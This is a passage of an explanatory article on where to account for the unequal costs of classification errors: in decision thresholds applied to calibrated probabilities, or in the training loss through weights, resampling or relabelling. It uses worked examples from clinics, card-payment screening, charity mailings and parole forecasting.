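# Where to put the costs of errors: calibrated probabilities or the training loss

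## Probabilities, costs and thresholds

Hospitals, banks and courts use predictive models to support yes-or-no decisions: whether to refer a patient, approve a loan or release a defendant before trial. A model can flag a case it shouldn't (a false positive) or miss one it should flag (a false negative). These errors rarely do equal harm, and someone has to judge how much worse one is than the other, because data alone can't settle it. Some statisticians and machine-learning researchers train the model to report calibrated probabilities and apply the costs of errors later, when someone makes a decision. Others build the costs into the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimize. Both approaches start from the same decision theory.

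### The cost matrix and the threshold

Take a clinic that has to decide which patients to send for a follow-up test for a serious disease. A model reads each patient's record and outputs a probability p that the patient has the disease. The clinic flags the patient or does not, and the patient has the disease or does not, which makes four outcomes. A cost matrix puts a price on each:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
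|---|---|---|
| Clinic flags | true positive: 0 | false positive: C_FP |
| Clinic does not flag | false negative: C_FN | true negative: 0 |

The costs of errors need not be monetary. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) also allows for wasted time and the severity of an illness.

The clinic wants the choice with the lower expected cost, which is the cost of each possible error multiplied by its probability, summed. Flagging is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not flagging is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

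(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and, after collecting the terms in p, when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Doubling both costs doesn't change it, so the decision depends on the cost matrix only through the cost ratio C_FN / C_FP, which is how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. At a cost ratio of 10 the threshold is 1/11 (9.1%), and at 20 it is 1/21 (4.8%).

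If a patient's predicted probability of disease is 6% and a false positive has a cost of 1, testing her has an expected cost of 0.94. Not testing her has an expected cost of 0.60 if a false negative is 10 times as costly as a false positive, and 1.20 if it is 20 times as costly. The clinic should therefore test her only in the second case, although nothing about her or the model has changed. That decision is rational even though she is almost certainly healthy. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

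The two zeros in the matrix are a simplification, since a follow-up test is a burden on a sick patient too. The rule depends on the difference between the two entries in each column: how much better off a sick patient is for being flagged, and how much worse off a healthy one is. The classic medical version, by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, uses these differences. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. B/H corresponds to the cost ratio. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses the same reasoning to derive two thresholds, because the doctor has three options: withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing.

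Writing down a coherent cost matrix is harder than it looks. Elkan criticizes the one supplied with a well-known German credit dataset, in which refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a defaulter costs 5, and both correct decisions cost nothing. A refused customer brings the bank the same cash flow whether or not he would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. They differ because the matrix measures costs against different baselines. This error distorts any total cost the bank computes. In this case it doesn't change the threshold, a 1/6 chance of default, because the difference in cost between lending and refusing is still correct for each type of customer.

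The rule also makes assumptions that may not hold in real cases. It uses the same matrix for every case, but the loss from a fraudulent payment grows with the payment, and the burden of a medical test varies from patient to patient. It also assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails where doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because the rule then counts the event twice, once in the probability and once in the harm.

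### Reading a threshold backwards

The formula can also be inverted, so a threshold t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies this to prostate cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man whose threshold was 50% would consider the two errors equally bad, which Vickers and colleagues think few men would do.

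Clinicians can choose very different thresholds for the same decision. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, a cost ratio of 9, but that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. These thresholds imply cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5, so clinicians considering the same model and operation differed by a factor of more than twelve on how bad it is to miss a cancer relative to a false alarm.

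It is easy to confuse the cost ratio with the error ratio, the number of false positives that a system makes for each false negative. Suppose the clinic's model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

| Predicted probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 |
| 6% | 200 | 12 |
| 31% | 100 | 31 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the clinic flags only the last group and makes 69 false positives and 19 false negatives, an error ratio of 3.6. At a cost ratio of 20, it flags the last two groups and makes 257 false positives and 7 false negatives, an error ratio of about 37. Doubling the cost ratio raised the error ratio tenfold. The cost ratio is a judgment about harm, but the error ratio also depends on how common the disease is and how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it, so nobody can calculate one ratio from the other alone.

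### Calibration

All of this requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that 6% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 6% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. In symbols, P(disease | model outputs s) = s for every value s. The clinic's table satisfies this in each row, with 7 of 700 cases positive (1%), 12 of 200 (6%) and 31 of 100 (31%).

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a set of rain forecasts published in 1920. On the 15 occasions when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 40 to 49%, it rained 8 times, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions, so no single prediction can confirm or refute it.

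A calibrated model can also be wrong about individual probabilities. The 200 patients at 6% might consist of 100 whose true risk is 2% and 100 whose true risk is 10%, and the model would still be calibrated. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, demonstrated this with computer-generated documents, for which they could calculate the true probability that each belonged to a given topic. A standard logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated but far off on individual documents. Calibration can be checked, but they also proved that when hardly any cases repeat, no procedure can reliably tell from a validation sample whether a model's outputs are close to the true individual probabilities.

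Gao and colleagues show that if a decision-maker sees only a calibrated model's output, flagging cases at a threshold of C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) gives the lowest expected cost of any rule based on that output. However, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) note in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that a better model might extract more information from the same patient records.

A threshold reflects the intended cost ratio only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the clinic's model reported twice the true risk, a 9.1% threshold would flag patients from a true risk of 4.5% upwards, and the clinic would be acting on a cost ratio of 21 while believing it had chosen 10. A model that underestimates risk can be worse than no model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* cites a prostate cancer model that did less good than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy, because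 it underestimated the risk of cancer.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A second model that ignores the records and gives every patient the base rate, the overall share of patients with the disease (here 5%), is perfectly calibrated, because 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill. But it can only flag everyone or no one. At a cost ratio of 10, 5% falls below the threshold, so the clinic tests nobody and misses all 50 cases, at a cost of 500, compared with 259 for the first model. At a ratio of 20, the clinic tests all 1,000 patients, at a cost of 950, compared with 397 for the first model. Ferrer and Ramos use such a model to argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for usefulness. A model that separates ill patients from healthy ones well can serve the clinic far better even if its probabilities are somewhat off, and recalibration, which adjusts the outputs to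 match observed frequencies, can often correct them.

### Proper scoring rules

Something has to reward a model for being both calibrated and informative. Proper scoring rules do this. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

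p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is zero only at q = p, so the model's best output is the true probability, p.

Some plausible losses lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference between q and the outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected loss is p + q(1 − 2p). For the patient at 6%, this is lowest at q = 0. A model that learned from this loss would assign a zero probability of disease to her and to every other patient with a risk below one half.

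Log loss is the most important proper scoring rule in practice. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Developers commonly train neural networks on it, usually calling it cross-entropy. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives an event zero probability and the event occurs, the loss is infinite.

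Both rules can distinguish between the clinic's two models, which calibration could not do. The model with three groups has an average Brier score of 0.040, and the base-rate model has 0.048. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap comes from the first model's ability to tell patients apart.

### Two places for the cost ratio

The clinic can apply its cost ratio at either of two points. The example is again the patient at 6%, with a cost ratio of 10.

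Costs in the decision rule: patient records → training on log loss → output 6% → compare with 9.1% → do not flag.

One way to account for the costs of errors is to include them in the training loss. The model is trained on patient records with a loss weighted by the cost ratio, and its output for each patient is then compared with a threshold of 50%. A patient with an output of 39% is therefore not flagged.

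In the second pipeline, each patient with the disease counts ten times in the loss, through a weight or repeated copies in the data. Odds of 6 to 94 become 60 to 94, so a flexible enough model outputs 39%. This score combines the patient's probability of disease with the costs of errors, so the clinic should not tell her that it is her chance of being ill. If the clinic raises the cost ratio to 20, both pipelines start to flag her. The first still outputs 6%, but its threshold falls to 4.8%. The second must be retrained, after which it outputs 56%.

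The decisions agree here because the imagined model can represent the true probabilities exactly. Much of the dispute concerns models that cannot represent them exactly. Elkan recommends the first pipeline, and the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, describes the task similarly. Its *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* divides classification into a statistical problem, predicting probabilities, and a decision problem, acting on them. But the library's default is a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Using that default with a calibrated model assumes a cost ratio of 1, even if the developer never considered costs.

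Some systems account for the costs of errors both in training and in the decision threshold. The software in *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* gives the rarer positive cultures extra weight during training and then flags at 0.3 by default, to miss fewer infections. Taken alone, a threshold of 0.3 implies that a missed infection counts about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. But the training weights also make the system more likely to flag a patient, so the ratio it acts on is probably a good deal higher than a doctor would infer from the threshold alone.

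### Legible, revisable, auditable

The cost ratio determines who gets tested, whether it is applied to calibrated probabilities or built into the training loss, and people outside the development team have an interest in it. Three questions help to compare designs, and each can be asked about a real system.

If a clinic publishes its threshold on calibrated probabilities, a patient it did not flag can work out, in one line of arithmetic, how many unnecessary tests the clinic treats as equal to one missed case. A threshold in a configuration file that nobody outside the clinic has seen is no more useful to her than a weight in a training script.

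If the clinic decides that a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless test, rather than 10 times, what does it have to rebuild? The spread of opinion over ADNEX suggests that this situation is common. Hospitals in different countries may want to run the same model at very different cost ratios.

To check that the system applies the ratio the clinic states, an outside auditor needs the predictions, the outcomes, the threshold and an account of any weighting or resampling in training. In medicine, a reporting guideline covers part of this. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report, arguing that gaps in reporting keep regulators, patients and other readers from appraising the model. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, one of the items requires authors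 to justify resampling and recalibration. The guideline is for people who publish studies, and a clinic that buys a finished product may never see such a report.

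## The case for training probabilities and applying costs at the decision

Elkan advised developers to train on the data as given, whatever the errors cost, and then use the predicted probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. In 2001, most developers instead made classifiers sensitive to costs by rebalancing the training set. They duplicated, deleted or weighted cases until a standard algorithm, with its built-in threshold of 50%, made the decisions they wanted.

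### Why rebalancing changes little

Elkan considered rebalancing valid and proved a formula for doing it correctly, which he believed nobody had published. If a developer wants a 50% threshold to produce the same decisions as a threshold of t, she can multiply the number of negative training cases by t / (1 − t). At the clinic's threshold of 1/11 the factor is 1/10, so the clinic would keep one healthy patient in ten, or keep them all and give each a weight of 0.1. Counting every ill patient ten times has the same effect.

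He objected that, with the standard learning methods of the time, all this work does little more than move the threshold, which a developer can do directly.

A Bayesian classifier learns what the records of ill patients look like and, separately, what the records of healthy patients look like. It then combines the two with the base rate:

P(ill | record) = P(record | ill) × P(ill) / P(record).

If the clinic randomly deletes nine in ten healthy patients' records, the description of healthy patients is based on less data but is otherwise the same. Only the base rate P(ill) changes. This raises every patient's odds of being ill by the same factor, so the ranking of patients doesn't change, and a lower threshold on the original model would have flagged the same people.

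A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions and predicts from the share of positives in each final group, or leaf. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes, according to a measure of how mixed the resulting groups are. Elkan proved that changing the class balance never changes which question the algorithm picks if the measure is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of positives in a group. Other measures don't have this property exactly, but they have a similar shape, so he expected rebalancing to have only a small effect on how the tree grows.

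Pruning is an exception, because class balance affects it a great deal. Many algorithms cut back branches that don't improve accuracy. When positives are rare, the widely used C4.5 algorithm often prunes the tree to a single leaf that classifies every case as negative. Elkan's remedy was to skip pruning and smooth the leaf probabilities instead.

Some experimental evidence supports Elkan. Maloof, in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, so they offered the same trade-offs. Elkan's analysis covers only Bayesian classifiers and single decision trees, but clinical studies have since examined resampling in other models.

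### From a trained model to a written threshold

The clinic would first train its model on log loss, weighting every patient equally. It would then check calibration on patients left out of training. The usual tool is a reliability diagram, which groups the predictions into bins and plots the share of positives in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

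The choice of bins affects what the diagram shows. Silva Filho and colleagues plot 123 rain forecasts from 1920 with ten, five and two bins. The five-bin diagram shows that the higher forecasts were about ten percentage points too low. Two bins hide too much detail, and very narrow bins would hold too few forecasts to give a reliable share. A clinic with a 9.1% threshold should look most closely at the bins near that value.

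If the points stray from the diagonal, the clinic can recalibrate. It uses held-out cases to learn a map from the model's raw scores to probabilities and leaves the model itself unchanged. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped logistic curve as the map:

c(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(s − m)))

Here s is the raw score, m is the score that becomes a probability of 50%, and w sets the steepness of the curve. The logistic curve suits underconfident models, whose outputs sit too close to the middle. Overconfident models need a curve that bends the other way, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the logistic curve is likely to make them worse. It will also miscalibrate a model that was already calibrated. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk, and fits the best step function that never decreases. This makes it more flexible, but with few cases it can fit noise.

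Next, someone has to supply the costs. Clinicians who can't name an exact ratio may still be able to rule out extremes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes how to bound the threshold from both sides. A threshold is too low if the harms of acting outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before acting. Suppose the clinic's doctors rule out anything below 4% or above 15% and agree on a cost ratio of 10, which puts the threshold at 9.1%. The clinic writes down the ratio, the threshold, the reasons for them and the model version they apply to.

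If the clinic later moves to a ratio of 20, it edits that record and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also search for the lowest-cost threshold on uncalibrated scores, but they have to repeat the search whenever the costs change. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the great advantage of recalibration is that doing it once works for every possible threshold.

Elkan recommended that kind of search for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The search can lead to good decisions, but it makes the cost ratio harder to read from the threshold, a problem that recalibration avoids. On a badly overconfident model, a threshold of 0.1% might be right for a clinic with a cost ratio of 10. A patient who applied the formula to the published threshold would conclude that the clinic considers a missed case 999 times as bad as a needless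 test.

### Costs that differ from case to case

The clinic uses one cost ratio for everybody, but a bank that screens card payments can't sensibly do so. Elkan gives an illustrative set of values. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Working through the expected values, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

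(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The threshold is 15.5% for a $100 payment and 2.9% for a $2,000 payment. With calibrated probabilities, the bank needs only one model and this formula.

Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, studied a real case of this kind, using a charity's records of past donors from a 1998 data-mining contest. Asking someone for a donation cost $0.68. The charity should therefore write to a person only if

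P(donate) > $0.68 / expected gift.

Someone who would probably give $5 if they donated is worth a letter only if the chance of a donation is above 13.6%, while for someone who would probably give $25, anything above 2.7% is enough. The charity therefore needs the actual probabilities to decide who should get a letter. A ranking by likelihood of donating isn't enough, because someone lower in the ranking may give much more.

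Getting them took some work. Only about 5% of the people in the training data had donated, and C4.5 with its standard pruning produced a tree with a single leaf. This tree was 95% accurate and useless for choosing whom to ask. Without pruning, the tree had many leaves with only a handful of people in them, and therefore many extreme probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan smoothed these towards the base rate b by replacing the raw share k/n, for k donors among n people, with

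(k + bm) / (n + m).

They set m to 200, so a leaf with two donors among three people gives a probability of 5.9% instead of 67%. Smoothing narrowed the range of estimates from 0–100% to 2.2–10.2%.

On the 96,367 people in the test set, smoothing reduced the mean squared error from 0.102 to 0.096 (this measure counts both outcomes, so it is twice the Brier score). But a forecast of 5% for everyone would also have scored about 0.096. By this measure, the unpruned tree's probabilities were worse than that constant forecast, and smoothing made them about as good.

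The size of the gift is also uncertain. A charity knows the size of a gift only for people who gave, and they are not typical of everyone on the mailing list. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, a companion report by the same two researchers, corrects for this with a method from the economist James Heckman.

Even so, the charity was an easy case, as *One-Benefit Learning* (Zadrozny, 2005) later explained. The charity had written to everyone in the training data, and not writing to someone had a known benefit of zero. In medicine, each patient usually receives one treatment, and nobody observes what another would have done. A hospital that wants a separate cost ratio for each patient may find the costs harder to estimate than the probabilities.

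### One forecast for many users

A weather service can't know what every farmer, builder and road authority stands to lose from a frost. Meteorologists have a simple account of how all of them can use the same forecast, called the cost-loss model. Flores and colleagues trace its costs to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Ångström, and the meteorologists J. C. Thompson and Allan Murphy later developed it into a general account of what forecasts are worth. A user can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and risk a loss L:

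| | Bad weather | No bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | C | C |
| User does not protect | L | 0 |

Protection costs C whatever happens, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so the user should protect when p is greater than C / L. This is the clinic's rule with a false positive cost of C and a false negative cost of L − C, because avoiding the loss would have cost C.

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of frost. A fruit grower can run heaters for $1,000 and would otherwise lose $20,000 of blossom in a frost, so her threshold for running them is 5%. She runs them, because doing nothing has an expected cost of $6,000. A builder can postpone pouring concrete for $4,000 and would lose $8,000 if it froze, so his threshold for postponing is 50%. He pours, at an expected cost of $2,400. They make opposite decisions from the same forecast, and each chooses the option with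 the lower expected cost.

If the service issued only a yes-or-no frost warning, it would have to choose one cut-off for both of them, and no cut-off suits both when the chance of frost is 30%. With a cut-off of 50%, the grower gets no warning and her expected cost rises from $1,000 to $6,000. With a cut-off of 5%, the builder gets a warning and pays $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,400. If the service issues a probability instead, each user can decide based on their own costs, and the forecaster never has to learn them. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar argument about the role of scientists.

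Proper scoring rules fit this division of labour well. Flores and colleagues restate a 1966 result that the Brier score is proportional to the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, equally weighted, if every user applies the threshold that matches their costs. Log loss is a similar average that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A developer who trains on either loss is in effect training for a population of users with a particular spread of thresholds, although few real populations have thresholds spread in those ways.

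A model that reports probabilities can also be adjusted for use where the disease is more or less common. Elkan proved a formula for this, which is equivalent to multiplying each patient's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the clinic lends its model to a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease instead of 5%, a patient's predicted risk of 6% becomes 11.9%. At a cost ratio of 10, the hospital should test her, though the clinic should not. The formula assumes that ill patients have the same kinds of records in both places, and that healthy patients do too. This may be false if the hospital sees more advanced cases.

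The separation also helps an auditor, who can use the stored predictions and outcomes to recount the errors at any threshold and see how a different cost ratio would have affected patients. She doesn't need the training data or the ability to retrain the model.

### Decision curve analysis

Medical researchers have built a method of evaluation on the same principle. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. It judges a model by its net benefit at a threshold t:

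net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The factor t/(1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so the formula converts false positives into an equivalent number of missed cases and subtracts them from the cases found.

At the clinic's threshold of 1/11, the factor is 1/10. The model flags 100 of the 1,000 patients, of whom 31 are ill and 69 are healthy:

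net benefit = 31/1,000 − (69/1,000) × 1/10 = 0.0241

The model has the same net benefit as a test that finds 24 of the 50 ill patients and never flags a healthy one. Testing nobody has a net benefit of 0. Testing everyone finds all 50 but adds 950 needless tests, for a net benefit of −0.045. At this threshold, using the model is better than testing nobody, and testing nobody is better than testing everyone.

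A decision curve plots the net benefit of the model and of those two simple policies over a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 1/21, for example, the net benefit is 0.030 for the model and 0.0025 for testing everyone. A doctor can find her own threshold on the curve and see whether the model would help her, even if she disagrees with the clinic about the cost of a missed case.

Averaging over all thresholds can rank the wrong model first. Flores and colleagues reproduced a simulation that Assel and colleagues published in 2017 to criticize the Brier score. One in five of the simulated patients had the disease. A highly specific test, which rarely flagged healthy patients, had the best Brier score, 0.14. A highly sensitive test, which rarely missed ill patients, scored 0.41, worse than the 0.20 for declaring every patient healthy. But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test had the highest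 net benefit, 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the specific test. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages costs only over a plausible range of thresholds. With a range of 5% to 20%, this version also ranked the sensitive test first.

### What published evaluations measure

Few machine-learning papers evaluate classifiers in this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to search 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, the share of correct classifications. Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, a cost ratio of 1. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

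At the health conference, 78.8% of such papers reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, a model that reported half of every patient's true risk would have the same AUC as a calibrated one, but a clinic that applied its threshold to those outputs would miss many more cases. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

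The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is too strong for a few misread papers to explain. Many of these developers probably train on log loss anyway, but according to Flores and colleagues, they often return to fixed-threshold measures when choosing between finished models. A team that does this can train for good probabilities and still choose the model with worse ones.

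### Probabilities near the threshold

These advantages depend on accurate probabilities, but the probabilities don't have to be equally accurate everywhere. If the clinic's model reports 40% for a patient whose true risk is 60%, the clinic tests her either way. If it reports 8% for a patient whose true risk is 12%, the clinic sends her home when it should have tested her.

Researchers have long known that inaccurate estimates are a weak point of estimating probabilities first and deciding afterwards. *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* describes this as one of the most efficient approaches to unequal costs, but adds that the estimates have often proved inaccurate. It proposes a method for lowering the cost of decisions without trying to improve the probabilities overall.

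Flores and colleagues give an example that counts against this position, though they use it to argue for better evaluation. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines and studies put the risk threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers trained two models with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and altered the training of one to use an internal threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the altered model was clearly worse, with a Brier score of 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the ordinary one. But between 1.66% and 3%, where doctors make the decision, its average cost was about 18% lower than the ordinary model's.

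Recalibrating the ordinary model might have closed part of that gap, but perhaps not all of it. The altered model also ranked women slightly better, with an AUC of 0.591 compared with 0.574, and recalibration can't correct the order when a model ranks a lower-risk woman above a higher-risk one. This is a single dataset, and none of the models distinguished well between higher-risk and lower-risk women. Still, in this case, training for a roughly known threshold led to lower error costs there than training for good probabilities in general.

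## The case for putting error costs into training

Parole boards in the United States have used statistical forecasts since the 1920s. According to *Balancing the Costs of Forecasting Errors in Parole Decisions* (Berk, 2011), almost all of these forecasts treated releasing a man who then commits a serious crime as no worse a mistake than keeping a man in prison who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody had decided that the two harms were equal, but the developers never stated a cost ratio, and a forecast built without one counts every error the same. Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants officials to name the ratio before anyone builds the model, so that it can shape the forecasts themselves.

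### The ratio nobody chose

Berk explains the trade-off with two Star Wars characters. A parole board that treats every prisoner as Darth Vader never frees a dangerous man, but it keeps every Luke Skywalker locked up. A board that treats every prisoner as Luke Skywalker frees the dangerous prisoners along with the harmless ones. Any policy in between trades one kind of error for the other at some rate, whether or not the board has thought about what that rate should be.

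The default ratio of false-positive to false-negative costs is usually one to one. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (Berk, Bleich and colleagues, 2014) points to the customary 50% cut-off in logistic regression, which implies equal costs.

When the outcome is rare, assuming equal costs can make a forecast useless. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) gives results for a model that predicted whether White offenders would be arrested for a violent crime after arraignment, the hearing at which a court reads out the charges. The developers treated a false negative as 8 times as costly as a false positive:

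| | Model predicts no violence | Model predicts violence |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest for a violent crime | 31,630 | 11,246 |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 1,527 | 1,975 |

The model's predictions are correct for 72% of these people. Predicting no violence for everyone would be correct for 92%, so a developer who judged models by accuracy would prefer to do that. If each missed arrest counts as 8 false alarms, the model's errors are equivalent to 23,462 false alarms, compared with 28,016 for predicting no violence for everyone. In return for missing fewer violent offenders, officials have to accept that 85% of the predictions of violence are wrong, compared with 5% of the predictions of no violence. A different cost ratio would change that balance, perhaps dramatically.

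Berk's argument is a good reason for officials to name a ratio, but it doesn't show that the ratio belongs in the training loss. Developers could still apply it through the threshold, as Berk and colleagues describe doing with ordinary logistic regression. The case for putting the ratio in the loss rests on doubts about the model's probabilities. The threshold reflects the officials' ratio only if those probabilities are close to the true ones, which requires the right variables and the right form of model. Berk and colleagues think it is very hard to make a convincing case for either. Researchers work with whatever variables they have, and nobody knows the exact shape of the relationship between, say, age and reoffending. Berk's *Algorithmic criminology* (2013) describes biased estimates as essentially guaranteed. If some of a model's estimates are bound to be wrong, a developer has reason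 to include the costs in training so that they influence where the errors fall.

### Weights, samples and labels

The simplest way to do this is to weight the classes, as the clinic did when it counted each ill patient ten times. The developer multiplies the loss on each positive case by the cost ratio r. For log loss, where y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and q is the model's output:

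weighted loss = −r × y × log(q) − (1 − y) × log(1 − q)

Berk and colleagues used weights to forecast which defendants would miss a later court date. They counted a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, because a judge who wrongly expects a defendant to miss court may keep him in jail. They therefore gave defendants who had appeared in court twice the weight of those who hadn't. They set the weights from this ratio before fitting any model, and used separate parts of the data to choose a model and to test it.

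The weights alone did not produce the desired result, so the team also made the model gradually more complex until its errors reached the specified ratio. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020), an earlier version of the 2021 arraignment study, says that hitting the target exactly is very difficult, but that coming within about 10% usually makes little difference. The 2021 study divides its 11,246 false positives by its 1,527 false negatives and calls the result, 7.4, the empirical cost ratio. This is a questionable way to check a cost ratio, because 7.4 is a ratio of errors, not costs. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) had already criticized the same confusion in an earlier forecasting model.

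Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. It works well with random forests, which combine the votes of several hundred decision trees. The algorithm grows each tree on a different random sample of cases, so the developer can draw cases with the rare outcome more often. The combined votes give a decision, so nobody has to estimate a probability first.

*Algorithmic criminology* describes a random forest built for a project to prevent homicides among people on probation or parole. It predicted who would be arrested for a homicide or attempted homicide, or become the victim of a homicide or shooting. About 2% of the people fell into one of these groups. Officials considered a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the developers built that ratio into the algorithm. The forest identified 77% of the future perpetrators and victims, and when it predicted that someone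 would be neither, it was right 99.6% of the time. But it flagged 987 people wrongly and only 153 correctly. The officials had accepted in advance that there would be many false alarms, and they adopted the system.

A third method changes the training labels. Pedro Domingos proposed the best-known version, MetaCost, in 1999, and Tian and Zhang (2018) summarize it in *THORS*. The developer draws many random samples from the training set and trains a classifier on each. These classifiers vote on every training case, and the votes are used to estimate the probability that the case belongs to each class. The developer then relabels each case with the decision that has the lowest expected cost, and trains a new classifier on the relabelled data.

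Suppose the clinic does this at a cost ratio of 10 and the votes reproduce its three groups of patients, at 1%, 6% and 31%. It relabels all 100 patients in the highest group as positive, including the 69 who are healthy, and the other 900 as negative, including 19 who are ill. The new classifier learns whom to test but does not estimate how likely a patient is to be ill.

MetaCost works with any learning algorithm and with more than two classes. However, it still depends on probability estimates, and bad estimates lead to bad labels. Tian and Zhang classify it as a thresholding method because it applies a threshold, though to the training cases instead of new ones.

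### A separate cost for every case

Class weights use the same cost ratio for everyone. If costs vary, the developer can weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars leaves the bank x + 20 dollars worse off than refusing it. Refusing a legitimate one leaves it 20 + 0.02x dollars worse off than approving it. The weights are therefore:

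| Payment | Weight if fraudulent | Weight if legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 120 | 22 |
| $2,000 | 2,020 | 60 |

A flexible enough model trained with these weights and using a 50% cut-off would refuse the same payments as Elkan's formula does with the true probabilities. A less flexible model would have to compromise, and the weights would push it to get the large payments right, because missing one $2,000 fraud counts about as much as missing 17 frauds of $100.

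The bank can get a similar effect by sampling. In cost-proportionate rejection sampling, one of the methods that Tian and Zhang compare with their own, the bank keeps each training case with a probability proportional to its cost. If it always keeps a $2,000 fraud, it keeps a $100 fraud about 6% of the time and a legitimate $100 payment about 1% of the time. It can then train any standard algorithm on the remaining cases, but it discards a lot of data.

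Hepburn, McConville and colleagues (2018), in *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs*, combined several proper scoring rules into a loss for neural networks, so that each case's contribution to the loss depended on its own cost matrix. They reported lower total costs than conventional cost-sensitive methods in credit risk assessment and music genre classification. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, applied a similar idea to pretrial detention. They let the costs of errors depend on the characteristics of the case and showed that reweighting a logistic regression is enough to account for these costs.

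### Training on the decision itself

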